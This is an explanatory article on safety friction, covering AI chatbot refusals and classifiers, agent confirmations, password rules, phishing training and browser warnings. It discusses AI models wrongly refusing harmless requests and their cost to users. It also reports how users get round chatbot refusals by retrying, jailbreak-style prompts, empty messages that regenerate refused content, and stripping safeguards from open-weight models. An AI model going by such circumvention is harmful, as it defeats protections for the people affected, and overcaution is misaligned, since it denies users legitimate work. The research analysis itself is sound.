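# Friction in AI Safety Measures: When It Reduces Harm and When Users Go Around It

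## What safety friction costs and how users respond to it

In AI safety, friction is any step, delay, warning, check or refusal that a safety measure puts between users and what they want to do. Examples include a chatbot that refuses to answer a question about poisons, a website that asks for proof of age, and a coding tool that waits for approval before it deletes a file. Developers, employers and governments add friction because they expect people to do a harmful thing less often when it takes longer or looks riskier. This works best when people have no easier way to do the same thing, but users of AI tools often have one.

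Before friction was applied to chatbots, designers of social media and "digital wellbeing" apps used time limits, lockouts and extra taps to interrupt habitual scrolling. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) review this work and report that these measures reduced distraction and mindless use but repeatedly annoyed and frustrated users.

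An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, acting on websites or handing work to other agents. This definition follows *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A safety classifier is an automated system that checks requests, outputs or actions and blocks those it scores as dangerous. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers produced by training, so anyone with the hardware can run it without the developer's checks.

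### Warnings, confirmations, verification and refusals

A warning, such as the familiar notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", gives the user information and leaves the choice open. Kıyak and colleagues tested that notice on medical students using ChatGPT to reason about diagnoses, and it did not change how far the students followed the chatbot's advice. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) cite this experiment in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, where they review how people handle false AI answers. They found that general warnings were among the easiest measures to deploy but had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. Part of the difficulty is that a user can doubt an answer, check it or decline to rely on it without doing the other two.

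A confirmation stops the process until the user approves. ChatGPT's cloud browser, for example, carries out web tasks on a remote machine. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it requests confirmation before an action that may be hard to undo or that creates a financial, legal or account commitment. The user should then check the recipient, the price and the proposed action.

Verification requires users to provide evidence of who they are. ChatGPT uses signals such as conversation topics and times of use to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18, and adds extra protections to the accounts it places in that group. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an adult placed there by mistake can have the protections removed by giving a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company.

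A refusal withholds what the user asked for. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) defines a refusal as a system declining a request in order to maintain safety and ethical standards. Refusals range from a curt denial to a longer explanation with alternatives, which users generally prefer. The model may refuse because of its training, or a separate classifier may block the exchange.

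The adult in the teenage version of ChatGPT is a false positive, a harmless action or request that a safety measure flags or blocks. The number of false positives for each real catch depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all actions or requests that are harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse added refusals on 0.38% of harmless queries, and that their successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is harmful and that the classifier catches every one. Most of the requests it blocks would still be harmless at either rate. In a million requests, it would block 100 harmful ones, along with about 3,800 harmless ones at the older rate (38 for each real catch) or about 500 at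 the newer rate (five for each).

A developer can always reduce refusals of harmless requests by letting more harmful ones through, so either error rate means little without the other. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, including under common adversarial techniques. Such an index measures how models respond, but studying what users do after a refusal requires different data.

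### Five things a user can do

A user who meets friction can comply, comply without attention, circumvent the check, substitute another service, or give up the task.

Complying means taking the safer course, such as checking a doubtful answer or cancelling an agent's mistaken purchase. This reduces harm whenever the original action would have been harmful. Some people accept the friction only afterwards. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental-health conversations with chatbots, one participant came to see the refusal as "just a machine trying to be safe".

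Users can comply with friction without paying attention. Chen and Gero had 24 people write short texts with an ordinary chatbot and with six versions that contained deliberate friction. One version required prompts of at least 20 words and capped the reply at about half the length of the prompt, so that the writer would do more of the thinking. One participant added long runs of repeated letters to otherwise ordinary requests, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text back in. Both made their prompts longer without necessarily adding any thought. Similarly, people may click "approve" without reading the request, and repetition makes this more likely (an effect called habituation, familiar from browser warnings). When users comply this way, the friction takes up their time without reducing harm.

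Circumvention means continuing to use the same service while evading or switching off its check. Some services let users switch the check off themselves. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that run from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". OpenAI says the latter carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu. Designers can limit the damage by keeping a second check that still applies when users turn off the first. For example, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, a user can let the agent visit any website without asking, but consequential actions still need separate confirmation.

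When users can't switch a safeguard off, they reword the request or try again. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public chatbot logs to examine what people typed after refusals. Among users of GPT-3.5-turbo in a set chosen for risky prompts, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal retried or escalated the refused request. Jailbreak-style tactics, which try to trick the model out of its safeguards, appeared in 17.3% of those messages, compared with 4.6% after the model had complied. Many users also sent empty messages, which made the model generate a new reply and frequently produced the content it had just refused. When these workarounds succeed on a harmful request, the refusal does not reduce the harm. These users were unusually persistent, so the 78% figure shouldn't be read as typical of chatbot users.

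Substitution means moving to a different service or tool that lacks the check. After refusals from ChatGPT, a participant in *Beyond the Single Turn* said, "I opted for Gemini." Google's Gemini has safeguards of its own, so a move like that may change little. Moving to an open-weight model is a bigger step. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that anyone running such a model can trivially disable the filters released with it, that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to remove their safeguards, and that nobody can centrally monitor their use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. A determined user who leaves the best closed model for an open-weight one therefore loses some capability, but perhaps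 less than a year of progress. Substitution can lower or raise total harm, depending on what the replacement can do and what safeguards it has.

Giving up the task lowers harm if the task was harmful. If it was legitimate, its value is lost and nobody is any safer.

How often refusals make people stop is hard to measure because people who send risky prompts tend to have shorter conversations anyway. Language models respond with some randomness, so the same model may refuse one prompt and answer a near-identical one. Kireyev compared whether users sent another message in each case. Refusals significantly reduced the chance of another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points, in seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data for a precise estimate. They had no distinguishable effect in the other six. The correction was large for some models, and for Koala-13b it shrank a raw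 gap of 21 points to 3. A refusal by GPT-4o reduced the chance of another message by 7.6 points among general users and by 2.9 points in the set chosen for risky prompts.

These are older models on research-adjacent platforms, and Kireyev warns against applying the magnitudes to consumer products. The data are also limited as evidence about harm because they end when the user stops typing, so the log looks the same whether the user dropped a bad idea or took it to another chatbot.

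### Adding up the costs and benefits

The cases that follow need a common way of weighing these responses. For one use of a service, chosen at random, the net benefit of a piece of friction is

net benefit = h[dH + s(H − H′)] − c − (1 − h)(aV + mL)

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| h | base rate: the share of uses that are harmful |
| H | harm from a harmful use if nobody intervenes |
| d | share of harmful uses that the friction stops |
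| s | share of harmful uses that move to another service |
| H′ | harm from a harmful use after it has moved |
| c | cost in time, for every user |
| a | share of legitimate users who give up the task |
| V | value of the task to a legitimate user |
| m | share of legitimate users who move to another service |
| L | extra expected harm to a legitimate user who moves |

The part in square brackets comes from comparing harm with and without the friction. Without it, expected harm per use is hH. With it, a share d of the harmful uses stops and does no harm, a share s moves elsewhere and does harm H′, and the remaining 1 − d − s continues and does harm H as before. Attentive compliance and giving up count towards d, while circumvention and inattentive compliance count towards the remainder. Harmful uses include accidents as well as malice, so an agent about to delete the wrong folder counts even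 if its user meant no harm.

In this example, with numbers invented to show the arithmetic, one use in 1,000 is harmful (h = 0.001) and does $1,000 of damage (H). Friction stops 30% of harmful uses (d = 0.3) and sends another 50% elsewhere (s = 0.5). It costs each user $0.10, or about twelve seconds at $30 an hour. No legitimate user gives up or moves, so a and m are zero. The result then depends on H′.

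| Harm after moving (H′) | Harm avoided per use | Time cost per use | Net benefit per use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | $0.55 | $0.10 | +$0.45 |
| $1,000 | $0.30 | $0.10 | +$0.20 |
| $1,400 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.00 |
| $1,600 | $0.00 | $0.10 | −$0.10 |

If harmful uses do the same damage after moving to the other service, the friction has a net benefit of $0.20 per use. If they do $1,600 of damage each there, it has a net loss of $0.10 per use, although it stops just as many harmful uses. Half of the harmful uses move and do $600 more damage each, which adds an average of $300 per harmful use. This cancels the average saving of $300 from stopping 30% of them, so total harm is unchanged and the net loss is the cost of the delay to users.

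More generally, friction lowers total harm only while H′ is below H(1 + d/s). With the numbers above, the benefit disappears once the other service is 60% more harmful. If friction stopped only 5% of harmful uses and moved 75%, a service 7% more harmful would cancel the benefit. It is often unclear whether H′ is higher or lower than H. A weaker model gives an attacker less help, which lowers H′, but without monitoring nobody can notice the attacker and step in, which raises it.

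The base rate of harmful use matters just as much. If H′ is $1,000, the friction in the example breaks even when one use in 3,000 is harmful. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, the same friction loses $0.07 per use.

Setting a and m to zero makes the measure look better than it is. If 4% of legitimate users gave up a task worth $5, that alone would cancel the $0.20 gain. But a is a share of all legitimate uses, and a precise classifier doesn't affect most of them. If it wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, as Anthropic's newer system did, and 17% of those users (the top of Kireyev's range) drop a $5 task, the loss is well under a tenth of a cent per use. A prompt that everyone sees costs much more on average, even if each person barely notices it. The average understates the burden on legitimate users whose work is close to the forbidden subject and who meet refusals every day.

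Friction can also add more time than designers expect. In Chen and Gero's experiment, the writing task took 3.15 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot, and the 20-word rule added 3.41 minutes. All six versions with friction took longer on average than writing without AI. But participants felt more ownership of their texts and, with most of the versions, remembered them better. These frictions were meant to keep writers involved, and most safety friction gives users no such benefit.

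The formula leaves out how frictions interact. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, draws on earlier security research for the idea of a finite "compliance budget". People have limited tolerance for demands, and each demand uses up some of it. The phrase comes from *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008), which reports interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The burdens and benefits to the individual employee were key factors in the decision. If the budget idea is right, a pointless check wastes a few seconds and also lowers d for the next check.

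### Who pays

The party that imposes friction often bears neither its cost nor the harm that moves elsewhere. In the earlier hypothetical example with H′ at $1,600, the developer sees 80% of harmful uses disappear from its service, which reduces harm there by $0.80 per use. The delay costs its users $0.10, and the damage done on other services appears in other parties' incident reports. The friction is a clear success by the developer's own measurements, but everyone taken together is $0.10 per use worse off.

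Developers lose some business when annoyed customers leave, which gives them a reason to keep false positives down. But the loss can also fall on a different company. Kireyev points out that many consumer apps reach a model only through its provider's interface. These apps lose users when the model refuses their requests, but can't control when it refuses.

Within organisations, security rules can divide the people who write them from the people with work to finish. *Comply or die is dead*, an analysis of interviews with 126 employees, identifies a perceived conflict between security and productive work as one of the reasons for not complying. In schools, according to *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, teachers often have to check AI output and may become the last safeguard for systems they did not choose and have no time to monitor.

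The burden can also fall on the wrong users. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), on AI in scientific publishing, observes that sophisticated participants may adapt to a control while ordinary ones still bear its false positives and compliance costs. d is an average over all harmful uses, so it doesn't show which ones a check stops. If the people who could do the most damage are also the best at getting around the check, it stops the less harmful uses, and multiplying d by the average H overstates what it achieves.

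Users may notice before designers do that a safety measure burdens them more than it protects them. Cormac Herley argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice are behaving rationally, because the advice protects them from small direct losses but imposes larger indirect ones.

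## Password rules and the cost of following security advice

Security advice requires effort from everyone, often every day, while an attack harms only a few people each year. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Microsoft researcher Herley expressed both the effort and the harm in terms of users' time.

### The break-even burden

Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes each user more than that each day uses more time than it saves, even if it stops every attack.

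This limit is the break-even burden, the point at which the burden a safety measure places on each user equals the harm it prevents. If advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, and each victim suffers harm H, the yearly burden of following it has to stay below Δp × H. Advice that only halves the risk in the example has half the limit, just under 0.5 seconds a day.

Herley also misses this step once, when he discusses phishing, which uses messages and fake websites to trick people into handing over passwords. He assumes a victim rate of 0.37% a year and, again, 10 hours of clearing up per victim, and allows 0.36 seconds a day for following advice that halves the risk. But 0.36 seconds is the limit for advice that removes the risk altogether, so the right figure is 0.18 seconds.

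Herley counted 180 million American adults online and valued their time at $14.50 an hour, twice the federal minimum wage. Advice that takes each of them an hour a year costs $2.6 billion (180 million × $14.50) and has to prevent at least that much harm to be worthwhile. Advice that takes a minute a day costs $15.9 billion a year.

Herley accepts that strong passwords are better than weak ones, but he objects that advisers consider only how much their advice reduces risk and ignore the time users spend following it.

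### Password rules

Websites and employers commonly told users to choose long passwords, mix in digits and symbols, and avoid dictionary words. Users were also supposed to change their passwords often and never write them down, share them, or reuse them on another site. An earlier study by Herley and his colleague Dinei Florêncio found that the average user had 25 accounts but only 6.5 passwords. Following just the rule against reuse would mean remembering almost four times as many passwords.

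The protection users got from following these rules depended on the attack. Phishing sites and keyloggers (malicious software that records what someone types) capture strong passwords as easily as weak ones. Length and symbols help against guessing, but Herley argues that a six-digit PIN is enough if a site locks an account after a few wrong attempts. The exception is an attacker who can guess offline, where no lockout applies, for example after stealing a site's password file. Changing a password helps only if the user does it after the password is stolen and before the thief tries to use it. Writing a password down and keeping it in a wallet exposes it to people who can reach the wallet, but not to remote attackers.

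Herley also thought that using a different password for each site had only a minor benefit. That judgement looks weaker today, because attackers routinely use automated tools to try passwords stolen from one site on others.

He had no data on how many accounts were lost because of weak or old passwords, so he couldn't calculate the benefit of any single rule. Instead, he used PayPal's fraud losses as an upper limit on the benefit of all the rules combined.

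### What PayPal's fraud rate measured

Michael Barrett, PayPal's security chief, had put the company's total fraud at 41 basis points, or 0.41%. Herley treated this as a share of PayPal's revenue, wrote it as 0.49%, and calculated fraud losses of $8.8 million a year. Divided among 70 million active users, that is 12.6 cents each, or about one minute's pay at the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. By this estimate, following all of PayPal's security advice should take a user no more than a minute a year.

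The 41 basis points were almost certainly a share of payment volume, the total amount of money that users sent. PayPal's revenue, mostly fees on those payments, is far smaller. In the interview that Herley cites, Computer Weekly's *PayPal security measures help stamp out fraud*, Barrett compares the rate with those of credit card companies but doesn't say what it is a percentage of. But eBay's *Form 10-K*, the 2008 annual report of PayPal's owner at the time, defines PayPal's loss rate as a share of payment volume, and reports 0.35% for 2006 and 0.29% for 2007. In STVP's *Coping with Fraud* (2024), a talk about PayPal's early years, the speaker also gives fraud as a share of total volume, 0.55% by the end of 2001.

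The revenue reading also gives an implausibly small total. PayPal handled $47.5 billion in 2007, and 0.29% of that is about $138 million, more than 15 times Herley's figure for all fraud.

| | Herley's estimate | Recomputed on volume |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual fraud | $8.8 million | $247 million (0.41% of $60.1 billion) |
| Per active account (70 million) | $0.126 | $3.52 |
| Time limit at $7.25 an hour | 1 minute a year | 29 minutes a year |
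| Time limit at $14.50 an hour | 0.5 minutes a year | 15 minutes a year |

The recomputed column combines the 2008 payment volume from the annual report, the number of active accounts that eBay (2009) announced with its results, and a fraud rate that Barrett quoted earlier. Using the 2007 loss rate of 0.29% instead gives a limit of about 21 minutes at $7.25 an hour. With either rate, Herley's limit was too low by a factor of at least 20.

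The new limit is still too high, because it assumes that better password habits could prevent all of PayPal's fraud. Barrett said in Dark Reading's *PayPal CSO* that phishing was not among the company's top five causes of loss and that ordinary credit card fraud was a much bigger danger. If password attacks made up a tenth of the total, the limit would fall to about three minutes a year, which is enough time to choose a good password and perhaps replace it once, but not to do a daily check.

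### Reading web addresses

Early phishing sites often had numeric addresses, so advisers told users to distrust those. Phishers then registered lookalike addresses, such as "paypa1" with a numeral in place of the last letter. Later they put a company's genuine address at the front of a longer one that they controlled. Each trick required another rule, and the rules had exceptions. The Bank of Ireland, for example, ran its online banking at an address that did not contain its name. A user who learned every rule could recognise some fake sites, but could never be certain that a site was genuine.

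Herley estimated that phishing directly costs Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents per online adult. At $7.25 an hour, that is worth less than three minutes of a user's time. He separately estimated that the average user spends 2.2 minutes a year cleaning up after phishing, but he didn't add the two together. At $14.50 an hour, the 33 cents is worth 1.4 minutes, so advice against phishing could save the average user at most about 3.6 minutes a year. Someone who spends a minute a day checking web addresses spends 365 minutes a year, about 100 times as much.

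This result is much more robust than the PayPal estimate, because spending a minute a day would still not be worth it even if Herley's phishing figures were too low by a factor of 50. He applied the same reasoning to browser certificate warnings, which he believed were almost all false alarms.

### Harm to others, rare disasters and refunds

Herley argues that users act rationally when they ignore the advice, and that following it would leave the population as a whole worse off. One claim could be true without the other, but both depend on what he counts as harm.

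Herley counts the victim's own time and money and the bank's losses, but an employee who gives away a hospital password can also harm patients. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) cites US government figures showing more than 725 large health-data breaches in 2023, covering over 133 million records. Suppose each attack in the 1% example also costs other people $1,450, ten times the value of the victim's 10 hours. The limit then rises from one second a day to about 11. But the user doesn't pay the extra cost, so they have no more reason than before to follow the advice. Herley may therefore be right about why people ignore a rule even when society would gain if they obeyed it.

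Rare, very large losses are harder to include in this calculation. Herley criticises security experts for quoting the worst case when the average user loses almost nothing. The average loss is the right figure to compare with the time every user spends following the advice, but a few enormous losses can make up most of that average. If one user in 10,000 loses $100,000 each year, the average user's expected loss rises by $10 and the limit in the example rises to about eight seconds a day. At one user in 100,000, the limit is 1.7 seconds. A survey of 2,000 people would probably find no such victim at either rate. Herley acknowledges that data on successful attacks are scarce, which weakens his estimates as well as the experts' warnings.

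Herley also assumes that banks cover almost all the losses. Wells Fargo and Fidelity promised to refund money taken without authorisation, and US rules capped a customer's liability for most unauthorised electronic transfers at $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days. Such guarantees may not help someone who is tricked into sending the money themselves. If the average victim lost $500 after refunds, the limit would rise to 4.4 seconds a day. His phishing estimate for the whole population does not depend on this assumption, because it includes the full $60 million, whoever pays it.

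| Change to the 1% example | Expected harm per user per year | Daily limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None: 10 hours per victim at $14.50 | $1.45 | 1.0 second |
| Victim also loses $500 | $6.45 | 4.4 seconds |
| Attack also costs others $1,450 | $15.95 | 10.8 seconds |
| One user in 10,000 also loses $100,000 | $11.45 | 7.8 seconds |

The extra amounts are invented, and each row is calculated as if the advice worked perfectly. Advice that takes a minute a day costs $88 per user per year at the same wage, so none of these changes would justify it, though they could easily justify a task that takes ten minutes once.

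Another problem with using actual victim rates is that some people already follow some of the advice, and the rates might rise if everybody stopped. The calculation is therefore a better guide to whether to add another rule than to whether to abolish all the existing ones.

### The compliance budget

Each piece of advice discussed so far has its own limit, but users receive many pieces at once. Herley counted 51 tips for ordinary users on the website of the US government's computer emergency team, each leading to at least a page of text. This volume matters because Beautement and colleagues found that employees have a "compliance budget". They comply up to a threshold, after which compliance declines.

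A rule can then do damage even if it passes Herley's test. An employee might tolerate only 10 minutes of security work a week. Encrypting portable drives takes five minutes and prevents 15 minutes' worth of expected harm, and locking the screen takes three and prevents 12. The employer then adds a password rule that takes four minutes and prevents five. Each measure is worthwhile by itself, but together they take 12 minutes, so the employee drops one. Dropping the password rule leaves the employer where it started, but dropping encryption instead saves one minute of work and allows ten more minutes' worth of expected harm.

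These numbers are invented, but Herley reports that employees in a real study, by Beautement and colleagues, routinely ignored orders to encrypt sensitive data on laptops and portable drives. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that draws on the study, adds that employees' perceived burden matters more than the measurable one. The perceived burden includes mental effort, delay, and having to restart an interrupted task. Some employees avoid it in ways that never show up as security violations, such as not answering email from home or not taking a company laptop.

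Interviews like those behind the original study can show that employees weigh demands against each other, but not how many minutes they will tolerate. Beautement and colleagues also think that managers can influence where employees feel that limit lies. In practice, this means rule designers should remove weak rules before adding more.

### What NIST changed

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the technical standards for US government systems, has since dropped two of the rules Herley criticised. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) state that services must not require users to mix character types or change their passwords periodically. A service must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

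NIST had already moved in this direction in 2017. According to Rolling Thunder Security's *NIST SP 800-63B Rev. 4*, the earlier edition said that services "should not" impose composition rules, and the new one strengthens this to "shall not". Many security policies outside government cite the NIST document or borrow its wording, according to the same summary, so the change is likely to spread.

NIST also added to the burden by raising the minimum length for a password used without a second check, such as a code from a phone, from eight characters to 15. The minimum is eight when there is a second check. The longer minimum goes against Herley's view that a short PIN is enough on a site with lockouts, but it makes sense if attackers can steal the password file and guess offline. Users now have one demanding rule when they choose a password, but they no longer have to replace a working one every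 few months. By Herley's method, effort required once per account is much easier to justify than effort required repeatedly.

The Microsoft profile *A fresh perspective on internet security* describes another way to make password rules less of a burden, which Herley and two co-authors had suggested. A site would let people choose any password unless too many of its other users had already chosen it, so only people who picked a common password would face any friction.

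### The phishing-training experiment at UC San Diego Health

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment on 19,789 full-time employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. In each of eight monthly rounds between January and October 2023, every employee received one fake phishing email from a set of ten lures.

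The hospital assigned employees at random to five groups of roughly 3,950. People in the control group who clicked a link saw only an error page. The other four groups received training pages that were either static or interactive, and either generic or tailored to the email that had just fooled the person.

Training reduced clicking only slightly. After adjusting for the lure, the month and other factors, trained employees had about 9.5% lower odds of clicking (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). Their average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of lure had a much larger effect. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

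More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Fatigue doesn't seem to explain this, because the completion rate was 23% for people seeing a training page for the first time and 24% for people who had seen one before. This is some evidence against a simple version of the compliance budget in which each repetition makes people less willing to comply. But employees may have had no effort to spare for the training to begin with.

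Among employees assigned interactive training, those who had completed a session later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who had not. The training may have taught them something, or conscientious people may be more likely to finish it. With static training, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Employees had to click repeatedly to receive several sessions, so this doesn't prove that the training did harm.

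The hospital also required every employee to take a security course each year, so the researchers had no untrained group for comparison. They found no significant relationship between how recently employees had taken the course and whether they clicked. If the course taught a skill that fades over several months, as earlier studies suggest, those who had taken it recently should have done better.

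Herley's method gives a less obvious result for the simulated emails. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that the hospital system has about 23,000 employees and that roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails a month could get past its filters, or about eight per employee per year. If training lowers the click rate on these by 1.7 percentage points, it prevents one click per employee every seven or eight years. Suppose that dealing with 12 simulated emails a year takes two minutes and that staff time costs $40 an hour. The training then costs $1.33 per employee per year in staff time, and it saves more than that if a malicious click does more than about $10 of damage on average. Embedded training takes little staff time largely because people skip it. This estimate leaves out what the employer pays the vendor and its own security staff.

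A small reduction in clicks may not prevent many breaches, though. An average of 13.8% of the control group clicked across the ten lures, compared with 12.0% of trained employees. If an attacker emails 20 people and needs only one to click, and each decides independently, the chance of success falls from about 95% without training to 92% with it. Large harms to patients make preventing a breach more valuable, as in the objection about third parties, but they add little to the case for a measure that prevents very few breaches.

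The experiment covered one organisation and counted only clicks, so it doesn't show how many people would have gone on to enter a password. It also didn't test whether training makes employees report suspicious emails faster, which could help contain an attack. Its result fits with a 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees that Ho and colleagues cite, which found no benefit from embedded training.

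Ho and colleagues suggest that employers may get more protection for their money from technical defences, such as physical security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. These still take some effort to set up and use, but they don't depend on an employee noticing that an email is fake. PayPal was pursuing a similar idea when Barrett gave his interviews. It signed its outgoing email and, as he told Computer Weekly, was asking the big email providers to discard any message that appeared to come from PayPal but lacked the signature, so customers would never see it.

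## Browser security warnings and what repetition does to them

PayPal's plan for forged emails would have removed the customer's decision, and browsers sometimes do the same. A browser shows an error page that the user can't get past when the evidence of an attack is conclusive, and a full-page warning with a way to continue when the alarm could be false. Many people let their browsers send usage statistics to the developer, so Google and Mozilla can count what users do next. Adherence is the share of warnings after which users take the safer course, which here means leaving the page instead of bypassing the warning.

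### What the warnings signal

A website proves its identity with a digital certificate, normally issued by a trusted authority, and the browser shows a warning when it can't validate the certificate. This can happen because an attacker on the network, such as someone running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, is impersonating the site. It can also happen because the site's owner let the certificate expire, installed one for a different address, or created one without going to an authority. Wi-Fi login pages can trigger the warning too. The browser usually can't tell these cases from an attack. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) cites an earlier finding that misconfigurations triggered false warnings on 20% of the thousand most popular sites using such certificates. Herley, as mentioned earlier, thought that almost all certificate warnings were false alarms.

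Chrome and Firefox base their malware and phishing warnings on Safe Browsing, a list Google compiles by scanning websites for malicious software and pages that try to trick visitors. These warnings reflect evidence against a site, whereas a certificate warning only means that proof of identity is missing. False positives on the list are so rare that Akhawe and Felt treat them as negligible.

With a list that accurate, Google could remove the option to continue. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues (2014), in *Your Reputation Precedes You*, give two reasons why Chrome keeps it. A determined user might switch off Safe Browsing to reach the page and then have no protection on later visits to other sites (circumvention), or might open the page in another browser that doesn't block it and face the same malware without a warning (substitution).

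### Responses to 25 million warnings

Between late April and early July 2013, Akhawe and Felt recorded 25,405,944 bypassable warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw during ordinary browsing. This was much better evidence of how users respond to warnings than laboratory studies, in which most participants had clicked through certificate warnings. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

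| Share of warnings bypassed | Firefox | Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most users heeded the warning. Users bypassed certificate warnings at least three times as often as the more accurate malware and phishing warnings in the same browser. All these users had volunteered to share data, so they may not be typical. Firefox's certificate figure is the weakest of the six because it comes from only 10,976 warnings shown to people testing pre-release versions, while Chrome's comes from 16.7 million warnings.

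### Why Chrome users bypassed more certificate warnings

Akhawe and Felt considered several explanations for the gap of 37 percentage points between Chrome's and Firefox's bypass rates for certificate warnings. One, which has little to do with persuasion, is that Chrome did not let users bypass certificate errors on a built-in list of important sites, such as PayPal and Twitter. These blocked pages made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings and 1% of Firefox's, and the study left them out of the bypass rates. Firefox users therefore saw more bypassable warnings on sites where they had good reason to be careful. If Chrome users would never have continued to those sites, this could account for up to 15 points of the gap.

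By default, Firefox stored a user's decision to accept a faulty certificate, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Suppose someone leaves one site after a warning but visits another nine times despite the warning. In Firefox, that produces two warnings and one bypass, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, it produces ten warnings and nine bypasses, a rate of 90%, though the person has taken the same risks. Akhawe and Felt didn't measure how often people returned to such sites, so they couldn't say how much of the gap between the browsers' bypass rates this explains.

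Extra clicks probably don't explain why Firefox users bypassed fewer warnings than Chrome users. Bypassing a certificate warning took three clicks in Firefox and one in Chrome, but bypassing a malware or phishing warning took one click in Firefox and two in Chrome, and Chrome users still bypassed more of those. About 85% of the Firefox users who reached the last step of the certificate warning went on to bypass it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people may decide once, when they see a warning, and that another click rarely changes their minds.

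*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) isolated the effect of design by putting a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome. The study compared the copy with Chrome's own warning and several variants over ten days in August 2013, using 130,754 warnings. Chrome users bypassed 67.9% of the standard warnings and 56.1% of the Firefox copies, a difference of about 12 points. The copy lacked Firefox's final confirmation box, which the researchers estimated would have lowered the bypass rate by another eight points. On that estimate, design explains between a third and a half of the original gap between the two browsers' bypass rates.

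The experiment also tested some popular design ideas, which had little effect. Pictures of a policeman or a criminal staring at the user changed the bypass rate by about one percentage point, in opposite directions. Redrawing the Firefox copy in Google's style made no real difference. The copy took two clicks to bypass, and 98% of users who made the first click also made the second. About 15% turned back at Firefox's own confirmation box, which showed technical information, so an extra step may need to be more complicated than a click to deter many people.

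### Google's redesign

Google then tried a more thorough change, which Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) describe in *Improving SSL Warnings*. Chrome's old certificate warning contained a long paragraph about certificates and "security credentials". The new one was titled "Your connection is not private" and had one sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. On a standard readability formula, the old text scored at an eleventh-grade reading level and the new text between sixth and seventh grade.

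The layout changed as well. The buttons for leaving and continuing had looked equally important, but the new warning made the leave button bright blue and hid a plain grey link for continuing behind "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this "opinionated design", because even someone who doesn't read the warning can see the recommended choice.

They tested the text and the layout separately on users of pre-release versions of Chrome in June and July 2014:

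| Text | Layout | Adherence | Warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | 30.9% | 4,551 |
| New | Old | 32.1% | 4,075 |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% | 4,633 |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% | 4,528 |

The grey version raised adherence by 27.4 points, while the new text alone raised it by 1.2. Google released the grey version to all Chrome users that August. Adherence rose from 37% in the last month of the old warning to 62% after the release, with more than 20 million warnings in each period. It was still 61% around the end of the year. If the new warning had worked only because it was unfamiliar, adherence should have started to fall by then.

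People did not understand the new warning much better than the old one. Felt and colleagues collected 7,537 answers to short surveys that showed the text of one of five browser warnings in a neutral layout. One question asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email. The correct answer was that a hacker might read the email, and the wrong answer was that the computer might get malware. The new text raised the share of correct answers from 37.7% to 49.2%, about what guessing would produce. When asked what information was at risk on a bank's website, 18% of people correctly chose bank statements, whichever text they saw, and most chose "All of the above".

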